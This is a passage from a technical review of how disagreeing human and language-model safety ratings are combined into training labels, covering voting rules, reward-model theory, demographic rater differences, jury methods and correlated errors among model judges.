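Averaging is better evidence against the majority vote, because both leave one label per response and averaging did much better (−0.229 compared with −0.158). Averaging doesn't preserve disagreement either, since ratings of 1, 3 and 5 and ratings of 3, 3 and 3 both become a 3. But it does preserve information about degree, which a majority vote on a five-point scale handles badly. If three people choose "disagree", "neutral" and "agree", no answer has a majority and the rule picks one at random. This may be why voting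 was hardly better than choosing a random rater. A majority vote on a toxic-or-not question, which most safety teams would use, might do better than it did here.

Averaging and voting may still have produced different numbers of training pairs, since DPO can only use pairs of responses whose ratings differ. A cleaner test would use the same number of pairs and training steps for every rule.

The experiment with rating scales has a similar problem. When the researchers merged the five points into three, the change in toxicity went from −0.242 to −0.225, and with a yes-or-no scale it was −0.198. The yes-or-no version left out everyone who had answered "neutral", so it had less data as well as less detail. Merging points also creates ties. Once "agree" and "strongly agree" become the same answer, two responses that differed only in that respect no longer form a usable pair. The raters never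 used the shorter scales, and they might have answered differently on them. The result is still a reason to collect finer ratings, because a team can merge points later but can't split them.

Using GPT-4o-mini to score toxicity adds some uncertainty. Two experts who rated 50 responses for toxicity and emotional awareness agreed with it 85% of the time on average, which is reasonable, but the sample is small. The model scored every rule's results, so its mistakes would distort the ranking only if they favoured the style of answer that one rule produced. A lower toxicity score also doesn't necessarily mean a better match with what the raters wanted, because a chatbot that gave bland answers to everything would score low even if the raters had found only some of the original responses toxic.

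### Several acceptable responses

All these methods assume that a comparison has a winner, or at least a degree of preference. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, argue that a question can have several valid answers and that picking one target hides the others. Their example is the year Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya gained independence in 1957, but Malaysia, which also included Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore, was formed in 1963. Both answers make sense to Malaysians, depending on the history they have in mind.

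The researchers asked 20 Malaysians to judge responses to 107 prompts about locally contested topics. Each prompt had three responses, and three participants marked each response as acceptable or not, with a short reason. They could accept any number of the responses. For 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each accepted by a majority of the participants who judged them. A rule that keeps only the most widely accepted response would have discarded the other responses that a majority accepted.

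Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. If each had accepted 65% of responses at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support, close to the 79% observed. The count therefore can't show that several answers were valid from different points of view. The participants' written reasons are better evidence for that, and Chua and colleagues report that these included coherent local, practical and cultural grounds for accepting the discarded responses.

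The results also show how much a tie-breaking rule can matter. The first response to each prompt won 57 times and the second won 36 times, although participants had accepted the second more often (220 times versus 212). With only three participants per prompt, ties for first place must have been common, and the rule may have resolved many of them in favour of the response listed first. The researchers had tried to make the three responses agree, disagree and take a balanced position, so a rule like this could teach a model to take one side.

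A Bradley–Terry reward model scores every response, so it doesn't have to discard a runner-up. If raters find two responses about equally good and split 52% to 48%, pooled labels give a reward gap of only 0.08, but optimisation can still turn this into a clear preference. With a KL penalty coefficient (β) of 0.1, a model that originally wrote both equally often would write the first 69% of the time, or 82% if each label were the majority vote of five raters.

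Asking raters whether each response is acceptable, as Chua and colleagues did, gives a team information that a forced choice can't. Suppose raters split 50:50 on two comparisons. In the first, every rater likes both responses. In the second, half the raters find A offensive and the other half find B offensive. The pooled gap is zero in both cases, but the model can safely write either response in the first, while the team probably needs a third response in the second.

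### Choices without a settled preference

Raters must choose an option even when they have no preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should find out whether recorded choices reflect preferences before deciding how to combine them. They draw on decades of survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people's answers to the same political question, asked at different times, were nearly unrelated. Later studies found that people often construct a preference on the spot, so they choose differently when the same outcome is described as a "90% survival rate" or a "10% mortality rate".

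Ghafouri and colleagues sort responses into four types and suggest a treatment for each:

| Type of response | Typical sign | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no view | Answers vary widely when the item is repeated | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference: the rater forms a view on the spot | Answers change with wording or context | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
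| Measurement artefact: the question or the rater's approach is at fault | Answers depend on presentation order, or raters read a term differently | Fix the question or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | Answers are stable across time and wording | Train on it, and preserve disagreement |

The types of disagreement are hard to tell apart in practice. For instance, repeating a question won't reveal that one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

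In tests on two datasets of human feedback, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's harm label for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. This shows that the choice of raters matters a lot, but not that the new labels are better, because removing any group of raters will reverse some close votes. A fair test would compare these changes with those from removing the same number of raters at random. The 18.6% figure also comes from harm ratings rather than choices between two responses. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two concrete responses is sometimes easier than answering an abstract question, and that many such choices probably reflect stable preferences, especially when one response is clearly better.

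Raters who choose without a preference also change which reward gap is correct. Suppose 75% of raters who have a preference prefer A, so the gap among them should be 1.10. If 40% of all choices are coin tosses, A's share of the votes falls to 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 65%. Pooled labels then give a gap of only 0.62. Taking the majority vote of three raters gives 0.94, and of five gives 1.18, both much closer to 1.10. Majority voting, which inflates the gap when every rater has a real preference, can therefore help correct it when many are guessing.

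This only works if the guesses favour neither response. If the 40% without a view always click on the longer response and B is longer, A's share falls to 45%. The pooled gap becomes −0.20 and the majority-of-five gap becomes −0.38, so voting strengthens a preference for B that most people with a view don't share. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency was systematic and biased in one direction in the data they examined. Showing the responses in random order keeps guesses from favouring either response if raters habitually click on the first one, but it doesn't help if they habitually choose the longer one. A "no preference" button would let some of these raters avoid guessing.

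## When the disagreement runs between groups of raters

Some raters disagree because they belong to groups with different experiences, and screening out careless raters does not remove that disagreement. If two groups judge an item differently, its combined label depends on how many people the team recruits from each group.

### Two majorities for one reply

Google researchers and academic colleagues built DICES, the dataset with the flat-Earth reply, to study such differences. As Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues explain in *DICES Dataset* (2023), they drew two samples from a collection of about 8,000 conversations:

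| | DICES-990 | DICES-350 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 990 | 350 |
| Raters | 173, in the US and India | 123, all in the US |
| Ratings per conversation | 60–70 | 123 |
| Safety questions | 24 | 16 |
| Main comparison | Between countries | Between age, gender and racial or ethnic groups |

Every DICES-350 rater judged all 350 conversations, so differences in the material can't explain a gap between groups. The team aimed for equal numbers in 12 groups, crossing three age bands with four racial or ethnic categories. After the team removed unreliable raters, the pool had 25 White, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial members. White raters made up about a quarter of the pool, well below their share of the US population. This balance is useful for comparing groups, but a majority of DICES raters isn't an estimate of what most Americans think.

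DICES also applies something like an any-flag rule within each rater's answers, since a single "yes" to any safety question makes that rater's overall verdict "unsafe". A rater with a 2% chance of wrongly answering "yes" to each of the 16 questions would call about 28% of safe conversations unsafe, so a group of careless raters could be mistaken for a group of strict ones.

In one conversation, the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree". The chatbot answers "Great!" and says it will be there when the user returns. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2024), in *Intersectionality in AI Safety*, report that 61 of 96 US raters called this reply unsafe and 35 called it safe. Only 36% of the 25 White raters called it unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters. The table shows how likely a majority vote would be to label the reply unsafe if a team drew its raters at random from each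 pool:

| Pool | One rater | Majority of three | Majority of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White raters | 36% | 30% | 13% |
| All 96 raters | 64% | 70% | 86% |
| Black raters | 70% | 78% | 95% |

Adding raters makes the label less random but more dependent on the makeup of the pool. In a large pool of only White and Black raters, the majority label would switch from unsafe to safe once White raters made up more than about 58% of the pool. Weighting raters by estimated reliability wouldn't help, because it gives less weight to raters who often disagree with the consensus.

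Raters from the other groups called the reply unsafe about as often as the Black raters did, so the White raters were the unusual group. With so few raters, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 7 to 60 percentage points. Homan and colleagues also chose this conversation as an illustration, and a gap this large would occur in roughly 2% of conversations even if the two groups held identical views. The history of lynching makes a real difference plausible in this case, but a team that searches hundreds of conversations for gaps will find some that are due to chance.

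### Training on one group's ratings

Ali and colleagues tested whether differences between groups carry over into a trained language model. They first compared how different groups of participants rated the responses about gender. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. They describe this as men rating the responses "18% less toxic", which overstates the difference. If 40% of women agreed that a response was toxic, the estimate implies that about 35% of men would.

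Participants also rated emotional awareness, meaning how well a response identified and considered the user's emotions. Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants of giving a higher rating, and conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals. Toxicity ratings didn't differ significantly by race or politics, so groups that differ on one question won't necessarily differ on another.

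The researchers then used direct preference optimisation to train separate models on each group's ratings, with equal numbers of ratings for the two groups in each comparison. They used the same seven base models and GPT-4o-mini scoring as in their other experiments:

| Groups compared | Measure | Average difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 | 0.010 |
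| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 | 0.001 |
| Female minus male | Toxicity | −0.035 | 0.002 |

Both scores run from 0 to 1. GPT-4o-mini gave each response a 0 or a 1 for emotional awareness, so a difference of 0.049 means that about five more responses in every 100 counted as emotionally aware. That is small in absolute terms, but training on everybody's emotional-awareness ratings raised the score by only 0.083 compared with no training. The choice of group therefore made more than half as much difference as training at all. For toxicity, the choice mattered much less: the gap between the female and male versions was about a seventh of the 0.242 reduction from training on everybody's ratings. (These comparisons are rough because the group models had less data. The study had 138 Black participants, who gave at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness, out of 5,475 overall.)

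Ali and colleagues describe the higher emotional-awareness scores as improvements. But GPT-4o-mini assigned those scores, and its standard for emotional awareness may simply be closer to that of White and liberal participants. A fairer test would have people from each group rate both models' answers.

It is also odd that models trained on ratings from Black and conservative participants scored lower, since these participants gave higher emotional-awareness ratings. Generosity alone can't explain this, because direct preference optimisation uses only which of two responses got the higher rating, and adding a point to every rating leaves the order unchanged. Either the groups ranked some responses differently, or their ratings produced different numbers of usable pairs, which could happen if a generous group often tied both responses at the top rating.

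The p-values also need care, because they combine results from seven models that all learned from the same participants. They show that these ratings had a consistent effect across models, but not that ratings from another 138 Black participants would have the same effect. The researchers could check this by splitting one group at random, training a model on each half, and measuring how much the two models differ.

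### How pooled comparisons add up

Most teams train a single reward model on everyone's comparisons without giving it the raters' identities as input. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, including the rater's identity, the day of the week and the instructions the rater followed.

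They prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on such data ranks responses by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. A response's Borda count is the average probability that a random rater prefers it to another response. The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward model flexible enough to give each response any score, a mild penalty on large scores, and raters who compare every pair of responses equally often.

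The reason is fairly simple. Leaving out the penalty, training stops improving the fit when, for each response *a*,

sum over *b* of (share of raters who prefer *a* to *b*) = sum over *b* of 1 / (1 + e^−(r_a − r_b))

The left side is the total of *a*'s winning shares in the data, and the right side is the total the model predicts. The right side rises with r_a, so a response with a larger total must have a higher reward.

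Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The winning shares are:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

Pooling the labels ranks B first, with a total of 1.4 to A's 1.2. (Averages give the same order, since every total is divided by the same number.) But A beats both B and C by 60% to 40%, so a majority vote of the whole population on each pair ranks A first.

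Solving the equations gives B a reward 0.31 higher than A's, so the reward model predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, when only 40% do. It would have fitted the 60:40 split exactly if the data had contained only A and B. With three responses, it has to fit three splits using one score per response, and no set of scores can do that here. Optimisation then magnifies the error. With a KL penalty coefficient (β) of 0.1, a model that originally wrote A and B equally often would write B about 95% of the time.

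With small panels, the majority-vote winner can depend on the number of raters. If three random raters vote on each pair, A beats B with probability 0.648, which gives A a total of 1.30 and B a total of 1.35, so B still comes first. With five raters, the totals are 1.37 and 1.32, and A comes first. Two teams that both report a majority vote could therefore train their models towards different responses.

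It isn't obvious that B is the wrong answer. Every rater puts it first or second, while 40% put A last. Someone who wants a broadly acceptable chatbot may well prefer the Borda result. The trouble is that the result also depends on things that have nothing to do with how people feel about A and B:

- Without C in the data, A would come first by 60% to 40%. A team can therefore change the winner by changing which other responses it generates.
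- If raters compared A with B more than twice as often as they compared either of the other pairs, A would also come first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters also gain an incentive to misreport their preferences. If a third of the raters who like A best falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's total drops from 1.4 to 1.2, level with A's. If more of them do so, A moves ahead. Paid crowdworkers who see one comparison at a time probably have neither the motive nor the knowledge to do this, but an organised group of users rating a public chatbot's answers might have both.

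Because comparisons don't record how strongly people feel, they can also hide a large loss to a small group. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most users prefer other information to details of the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. If 80% of users each gain 1 unit of benefit from the change and 20% each lose 10, the average benefit falls by 1.2 units per user, even though the comparisons favour the change by four to one. A reward model trained on numerical scores of those benefits would give a higher reward for keeping the information. But real ratings rarely measure benefit that well, and people who have never heard of the grant couldn't say what they would lose.

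Like Zhang and colleagues in *Diverging Preferences*, they propose a reward model that predicts a spread of scores. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the more harmless one, without telling the model which instruction applied. The predicted spread revealed where the two aims conflicted. Penalising responses with a wide spread also made the reward model much less likely to favour answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. A wide spread can alert a team to a hidden conflict, but it doesn't show which side should win, and caution isn't always the right default. The same penalty could remove the Pell Grant information if the model learned that users disagree about it.

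### Choosing whose judgements count

Several methods let the team make that choice openly. In *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022), the team specifies a jury, such as six men and six women divided evenly between four racial or ethnic groups. Like a model with a separate head for each rater, the *Jury Learning* model predicts every rater's judgement of a new comment. It draws a jury of raters who fit the description and averages their predicted judgements, then repeats this many times and takes the median of the averages.

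A jury of six White and six Black raters would call the lynching-tree reply unsafe, with an expected 53% of votes. With eight White and four Black raters, the expected share would be 47% and the reply would pass. Gordon and colleagues' system can find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its decision, so a team can see when a decision depends on who fills a couple of seats.

Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries for judging toxic comments. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the juries implied by the original dataset, and using them changed 14% of the classifications. The model also predicted the chosen jurors' ratings better than a standard classifier did, with an average error of 0.62 compared with 1.05. The choice of jury therefore has practical consequences, but these figures don't show that the new decisions were better.

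Like separate heads, jury learning needs many judgements from each rater. It also needs enough raters of each kind, so small groups are the hardest to represent. The moderators gave non-binary jurors 31.5 times their share in the original data, which suggests that the dataset contained few of them. Giving them more seats on the jury increases the weight of their predicted opinions without adding information about what they think.

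Fleisig and colleagues proposed a more specific choice in 2023, a method that identifies which group a text targets and then predicts how members of that group would rate it. For the lynching-tree reply, the relevant ratings would presumably be those of Black raters, and the label would be unsafe. The method assumes that a model can identify the target correctly and that the people targeted are the best judges of the harm. The second assumption is attractive for insults and slurs, but it doesn't help with bomb-making instructions or the flat-Earth reply, which target nobody in particular, and it doesn't settle cases in which the targeted group is itself divided.

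Chakraborty and colleagues introduced MaxMin-RLHF in 2024 to protect the group a model serves worst. The method infers groups from patterns in the comparisons, learns a reward model for each, and trains the language model to maximize the lowest average reward among the groups, with the usual KL penalty.

In the A, B, C example, suppose each group gets 2 points for its favourite response, 1 for its second choice and 0 for its last:

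| Response | 60% group | 40% group | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the model must always write the same response, max-min picks B. Mixing A and B does slightly better. If the model writes A a fraction *x* of the time and B otherwise, the larger group averages 1 + *x* points and the smaller one 2 − 2*x*. The lower average is highest when the two are equal, at *x* = 1/3. So, ignoring the penalty, the model should write A a third of the time and B the rest, which gives both groups an average of 1.33 points.

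This answer is close to the Borda result, but for a different reason. If the smaller group were only 5% of raters, pooled labels would put A far ahead of B, 1.90 to 1.05. A model trained with max-min would still produce B two thirds of the time, because max-min ignores the size of each group. That protects minorities, but it also gives a lot of influence to any small cluster of raters that the method treats as a group. If a few hostile raters consistently preferred harmful answers, max-min might treat them as the worst-served group and train the model toward their preferences.

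Max-min also requires knowing which group is worst off, which comparisons can't show. A Bradley–Terry model estimates only the gaps between responses' scores, so adding a point to all of the smaller group's scores would fit that group's choices equally well. But it would raise the group's average to 3 − 2x points and change the best mix to two thirds A. Someone has to decide what counts as zero for each group, and that is a judgement about fairness that preference data can't settle. One possible convention is to set each group's average score to zero.

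### Objections to weighting by group

A common objection is that members of a demographic group also disagree with each other. *A Framework to Assess (Dis)agreement Among Diverse Rater Groups* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) compares agreement within and between groups on DICES-350. Each group's score is the agreement among its members, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, divided by their agreement with everyone else, measured with a similar statistic for pairs from different groups. A score above 1 means that members agree more with each other than with outsiders.

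| Group | Agreement within group | Agreement with outsiders | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Black raters | 0.193 | 0.181 | 1.06 |
| White raters | 0.145 | 0.159 | 0.91 |
| Asian women | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

Half of the 20 groups examined scored below 1. To see which scores could be due to chance, the researchers repeatedly shuffled the demographic profiles among the raters and recalculated. After a correction for testing so many groups, only the score for White men was significant. The pool had just nine White men, and they called conversations safe almost three times as often as unsafe. For the average conversation, then, knowing that two raters are both Black is very little help in predicting whether they will agree.

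A broad category such as "women" can also hide opposite patterns. Homan and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 101,286 DICES ratings and estimated that White and South Asian women reported more safety risks than men from the same groups, while other Asian women reported fewer. A jury with half its seats reserved for women could therefore report more or fewer risks depending on which women filled them.

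The evidence is a good reason not to weight every item by demographic group. It doesn't rule out large gaps between groups on particular items, because an average over 350 conversations can hide a strong split on the few that mention lynching. A team could look for gaps by topic and confirm any it finds with new raters before changing the labels.

A system that predicts "the Black view" of a comment also risks stereotyping, because it treats millions of people as interchangeable. Gordon and colleagues answer that their model predicts individuals and never a group as a whole, so two Black jurors can vote differently. This is an improvement, although a model with few judgements from someone may have to rely on what similar people said. Teams can also avoid demographic labels and group raters by how they judge, as *Beyond Majority Voting* and MaxMin-RLHF both do. Raters then don't have to disclose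 their race, which 44 of those in Homan and colleagues' data did not do. However, the resulting groups are harder to explain to the public, and a cluster of people who misread the instructions could be mistaken for a minority with its own values.

Critics also ask who should choose the weights. If the team does, it can pick a jury that produces the answers it wants. Gordon and colleagues reply that a majority vote already involves such a choice, because it weights each group by its share of the recruited raters. They want the choice to be explicit so that people can examine it, and they suggest that the public could help select juries. They concede that their argument assumes a well-intentioned user. A sensible safeguard is to fix and publish the jury's composition before anyone sees how it changes the labels. Reasonable people will still disagree about whether seats should follow population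 shares, the chatbot's actual users or the people most exposed to the harm.

The most basic objection is that raters shouldn't decide these questions at all. A developer is responsible for its product and may set a policy for it, just as a newspaper sets rules for its comment section. Raters then only apply the policy, and a gap between groups is a sign of unclear wording or poor training. This argument is convincing when the policy is specific. If the policy bans instructions for making nerve agents, the team has no reason to give a demographic group extra votes on whether a recipe violates it.

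Ali and colleagues object that small groups of developers often define the norms, which can exclude other people's views. They want technical experts to serve democratic inclusion instead of replacing it. Their own results can't settle this, because a lower toxicity score doesn't show that a process was fair. But the objection is strong wherever a policy uses words such as "degrading" or "offensive", because somebody has to interpret them. A developer that bans content degrading to an ethnic group hasn't yet decided whether the lynching-tree reply is degrading. It could state in the policy that people in that group decide such cases. Predicting their ratings would then be one way to apply the policy, and the developer would remain responsible for choosing that policy.

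## Combining the labels of several language models

A developer with a written policy can ask language models to apply it. Many safety datasets published in 2026 get most of their labels from panels of models, and people check a sample or decide the hard cases.

### The case for model raters

Teams use language models instead of people to label data mainly because models cost much less. *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a training set of 1.5 million labelled images, user requests and chatbot responses. If three people each spent 30 seconds on every item, the labelling would take about 37,600 hours, or nearly 19 years of full-time work for one person. A team that changes its policy can also simply run the models again.

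Models also don't tire, and a team can show them the relevant rule with every item. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, gives five models a safety rule and asks whether the item violates it. Including the policy in the prompt seems to help a lot. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreement-Guided Agentic Data Curation for Multimodal Safety*, found that it cut the share of unsafe images that Gemini 3 Flash missed from 87.5% to 41.3%. But they had picked images that an older Gemini model got wrong without the policy, so any change to the prompt might have produced part of the gain.

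A model's close agreement with human raters on one dataset is weak evidence that it will agree closely on another. In *MME-Safety* (2026), GPT-4o chose the same level of harm as the human majority for 93.9% of items, with a kappa of 0.90. In *IndicSafe* (2026), which tests safety in South Asian languages, the same model's kappa with human raters was only 0.64.

### From separate votes to a final label

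In the usual procedure, several models label each item without seeing each other's answers, and a rule combines their labels. The team then sends the splits to stronger models or to people. Three projects handle splits quite differently:

| Data | First raters | If they agree | If they split |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardZoo | Three models from different companies | Keep the label | Human experts decide |
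| SafeAtlas-VL images | Two OpenAI models | Keep the label | Discard the item |
| SafeAtlas-VL requests and responses | Three guard models | Lowest or highest of five risk levels | Usually one of the three middle levels |
| Liu and colleagues' images | Three calls to one model | Keep the label | Debate, then a vote by three stronger raters |

Mo and colleagues built the GuardZoo benchmark from nine existing datasets. They call it human-annotated, but 62% of its labels came from the models alone, without expert review. The models' labels had to match on the categories of harm too, and 35% of the unsafe items belong to more than one category, so the experts probably received many items that were obviously unsafe.

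SafeAtlas-VL labels requests and responses with three guard models. Two output either "safe" or "unsafe", and the third, Qwen3Guard, also has a middle option, so there are 12 possible combinations of labels. The team thought a binary majority vote would blur the boundary between safe and unsafe, so it sorted the combinations into five levels, from "safe core" to "unsafe core", based on how often each combination went with unsafe content in two older datasets.

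This method has an advantage over counting votes because the observed rates already reflect the models' shared errors. If all three models tend to clear the same harmful items, the unsafe rate for "all three clear" will be higher. But the rates apply to the new data only if the older data resemble it. The team's comparison of datasets lists both older datasets as having only unsafe requests, so it is unclear how the team measured an unsafe rate for requests.

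Some of the splits may occur because a model is missing part of the input, rather than because the harm is borderline. Qwen3Guard processes only text, so if a user uploads a photo of a weapon part and asks how to make it, Qwen3Guard's label can't reflect what the photo shows. The five-level scale would record the resulting split as uncertainty about the harm.

Human raters compared pairs of items to check the scale. For items one level apart, the raters called the higher-level item riskier 62% of the time, called the lower-level item riskier 16% of the time, and otherwise judged them tied. For items at least two levels apart, they chose the higher-level item 80% of the time and the lower-level item 6% of the time. The order is therefore broadly right, but neighbouring levels overlap.

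Liu and colleagues used software to generate images close to the boundary of a policy. One showed puppies for sale in transparent compartments, like snacks in a vending machine, which might or might not count as animal exploitation. Three raters labeled each image. When they split, each rater saw the arguments for every label and judged again. If they still disagreed, a jury of three stronger raters took a majority vote. The first raters split on 38 of the 392 images. They agreed on 27 of these after debate, and the jury decided the other 11.

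This saves money, since only 2.8% of the images needed the jury. But the first three raters were the same model called three times, so their agreement mostly showed that the model's answers were consistent. Agreement after a debate isn't independent either, and the jury also saw the debate. *SLMJury* (2026) tested debates between small models about whether answers were correct, and none did better than its strongest participant working alone. That wasn't a safety task, but the result is still a reason to check debated labels against expert ones before relying on them.

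*Guarding with Judgment* (2026) gives people a larger role. Two people and a model label each item independently. For disputed items, a lead human reviewer and a second model each propose an answer, and three other people vote between the proposals without knowing who wrote them. This takes far more human time than the other designs, but the voters can't defer to a senior colleague or dismiss an answer because it came from a model.

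Panels can also determine which items enter a dataset. *AICompanionBench* (2026) started with 43,851 conversations between people and AI companions, and its next stage used only the 8,666 that at least two models had flagged. Harmful conversations that fewer than two models flagged can't appear in the benchmark, so a guardrail that misses the same kinds of harm could still get a high score.

### Which label a single vote can trigger

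A rule that acts on any vote for "harmful" is cautious, and one that acts on any vote for "safe" is lenient. The comparison of five rules in *Safety Direction Adapter* shows how much the direction can matter. The table gives the average gain in safety score, in percentage points, when the researchers added their safety patch to four families of models:

| Rule | Llama 1B | Qwen 1.7B | Llama 8B | Qwen 27B |
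|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 8.5 | 3.5 | 1.3 | 5.6 |
| Any favourable vote | 26.6 | 23.4 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| Phrase matching | 1.2 | 3.3 | 5.2 | 13.3 |
| Phrase matching, then majority | 3.7 | 5.0 | 2.7 | 9.9 |
| Phrase matching, then any favourable vote | 12.1 | 14.9 | 1.1 | 4.1 |

Phrase matching looks for wording such as "I cannot" and does not use the raters' votes. The any-favourable-vote rule counts a response as a refusal if at least one rater votes "refused". Compared with a majority vote, this rule made the gain look three to seven times as large on the two smallest model families, but smaller on the larger models.

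A simple calculation can produce both effects. Suppose the patch makes each rater 10 percentage points more likely to call a reply a refusal, and the raters err independently. The measured gain, in points, is then:

| Each rater's refusal rate | Any vote for "refused" | Majority | Any vote for "harmful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from 10% to 20% | 21.7 | 7.6 | 0.7 |
| Rises from 70% to 80% | 1.9 | 11.2 | 16.9 |

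The lenient rule exaggerates the improvement when refusals are rare. When refusals are common, the score can rise only slightly, because nearly every reply already has at least one vote for "refused".

The study's rule always let a single vote decide in favor of the model under test. On harmless requests, where refusing is the mistake, one vote for "answered" was enough. The choice of rule mattered so much partly because the raters often disagreed. All three gave the same label to only 22% of responses, while three coin tosses would all match 25% of the time.

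### How many independent votes a panel provides

Agreement between language models is usually weaker evidence that a label is correct than agreement between people. Models learn from much of the same text, and developers often refine them in similar ways, so the models tend to make the same mistakes. People trained with the same guide also tend to share mistakes, but they have different life experiences to draw on.

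Suppose *k* raters' errors have an average correlation of ρ. The variance of their average error is then 1 + (k − 1)ρ times what it would be if they erred independently. The panel is therefore worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent raters. As *k* grows, this approaches 1/ρ, so adding similar models soon stops helping.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation for nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, on items that 100 people had also labelled. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested models that chose between two responses. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured 21 combinations of model and prompt on product data.

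| Panel | Task | Average correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models | Sentence pairs | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 model and prompt combinations | Product data | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Five small models, two prompts each | Safety comparisons | 0.27 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | General comparisons | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | Safety comparisons | 0.60 | 1.4 |

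The number of effective votes measures how much independent information a panel provides. Hossain and colleagues point out that it doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

The figures for the most accurate models may be too pessimistic, because when a reference label is wrong, every model that answers correctly is counted as making the same error. The three leading models matched 92% of the reference labels for general comparisons. If 4% of those labels were wrong, three models with independent errors and the same measured accuracy would show an error correlation of about 0.43. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels hardly changed the result for the small models, but those models make so many errors of their own that a few wrong labels have little effect.

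Kohli estimates that panels of ten people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, about twice as many as the nine models. The comparison favours people, because the answer that most of the 100 human raters chose counted as correct, even if it was a common misconception.

When language models all agree on a label, they are wrong more often than they would be if their errors were independent. All nine of Kohli's models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong, compared with an expected 0.02%. *BabelSafe* kept an item only if at least four of its five models agreed, but human raters matched the resulting labels just 81.6% of the time on average.

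This matters for GuardZoo, where people didn't review the unanimous labels. Suppose three models are each right 90% of the time. If they err independently, a unanimous label is wrong 0.14% of the time, or about 28 of GuardZoo's 20,133 unanimous labels. If they instead give identical answers on 56% of items and judge independently on the rest, the correlation is 0.56 and a unanimous label is wrong 6.4% of the time, or about 1,300 errors. The true number may be lower, because GuardZoo's models also had to agree on the category. A team could estimate the error rate fairly cheaply by asking experts to check 300 randomly chosen unanimous items. The experts should find no more than one or two mistakes if the errors are independent, and about 19 if they are correlated as in the second case.

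### Choosing models for a panel

Using models from different developers only partly reduces shared errors. *SynthAVE* found an average correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more shared errors between models from the same developer. However, the 2025 paper found more shared errors between accurate models too, and each of Kohli's three most correlated pairs combined models from different developers.

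Weighting the models' votes doesn't solve the problem either. Dawid–Skene weighting scored 70.7% on Kohli's main dataset, compared with 72.0% for a majority vote and 71.8% for the best single model. On the other three datasets, the best model beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result, with a majority vote of 15 models answering 84.3% of legal questions correctly and the best model 90.5%. A team needs some trusted labels to identify the best model, but collecting a few hundred may be a better use of money than running a larger panel.

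Mixing strong and weak models looks more promising. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small ones, which raised the number of effective votes on safety comparisons from 2.0 to 3.1. The majority vote of all eleven was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the six leading models alone. With only 300 comparisons, that difference could be due to chance. The three models in the table were individually right 71% of the time on average, about as often as the combined group.

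### Disagreement between people that a panel misses

A panel's labels can match the human majority on every item without showing how many raters disagreed. If three models all labeled the lynching-tree reply unsafe, they would agree with most of the human raters. But a soft label based on their votes would be 1, even though 36% of the human raters labeled the reply safe.

Disagreement among models is also not a good substitute for disagreement among people. In Kohli's main dataset, the correlation between the two was only 0.30. Liu and colleagues asked two trained experts to label 100 images chosen because models had disagreed on them and 100 chosen without regard to disagreement. The experts disagreed on 24 of the first set and 17 of the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

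Some teams nevertheless train on soft labels from models. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the share of three classifiers that flag a chatbot's response. It counts a response as harmful when at least two classifiers flag it, but gives this threshold as 0.67. Two thirds is slightly less than 0.67, so code that used the number literally would require all three classifiers to flag the response. This soft label also estimates the share of similar classifiers that would flag a response, not the share of people who would.

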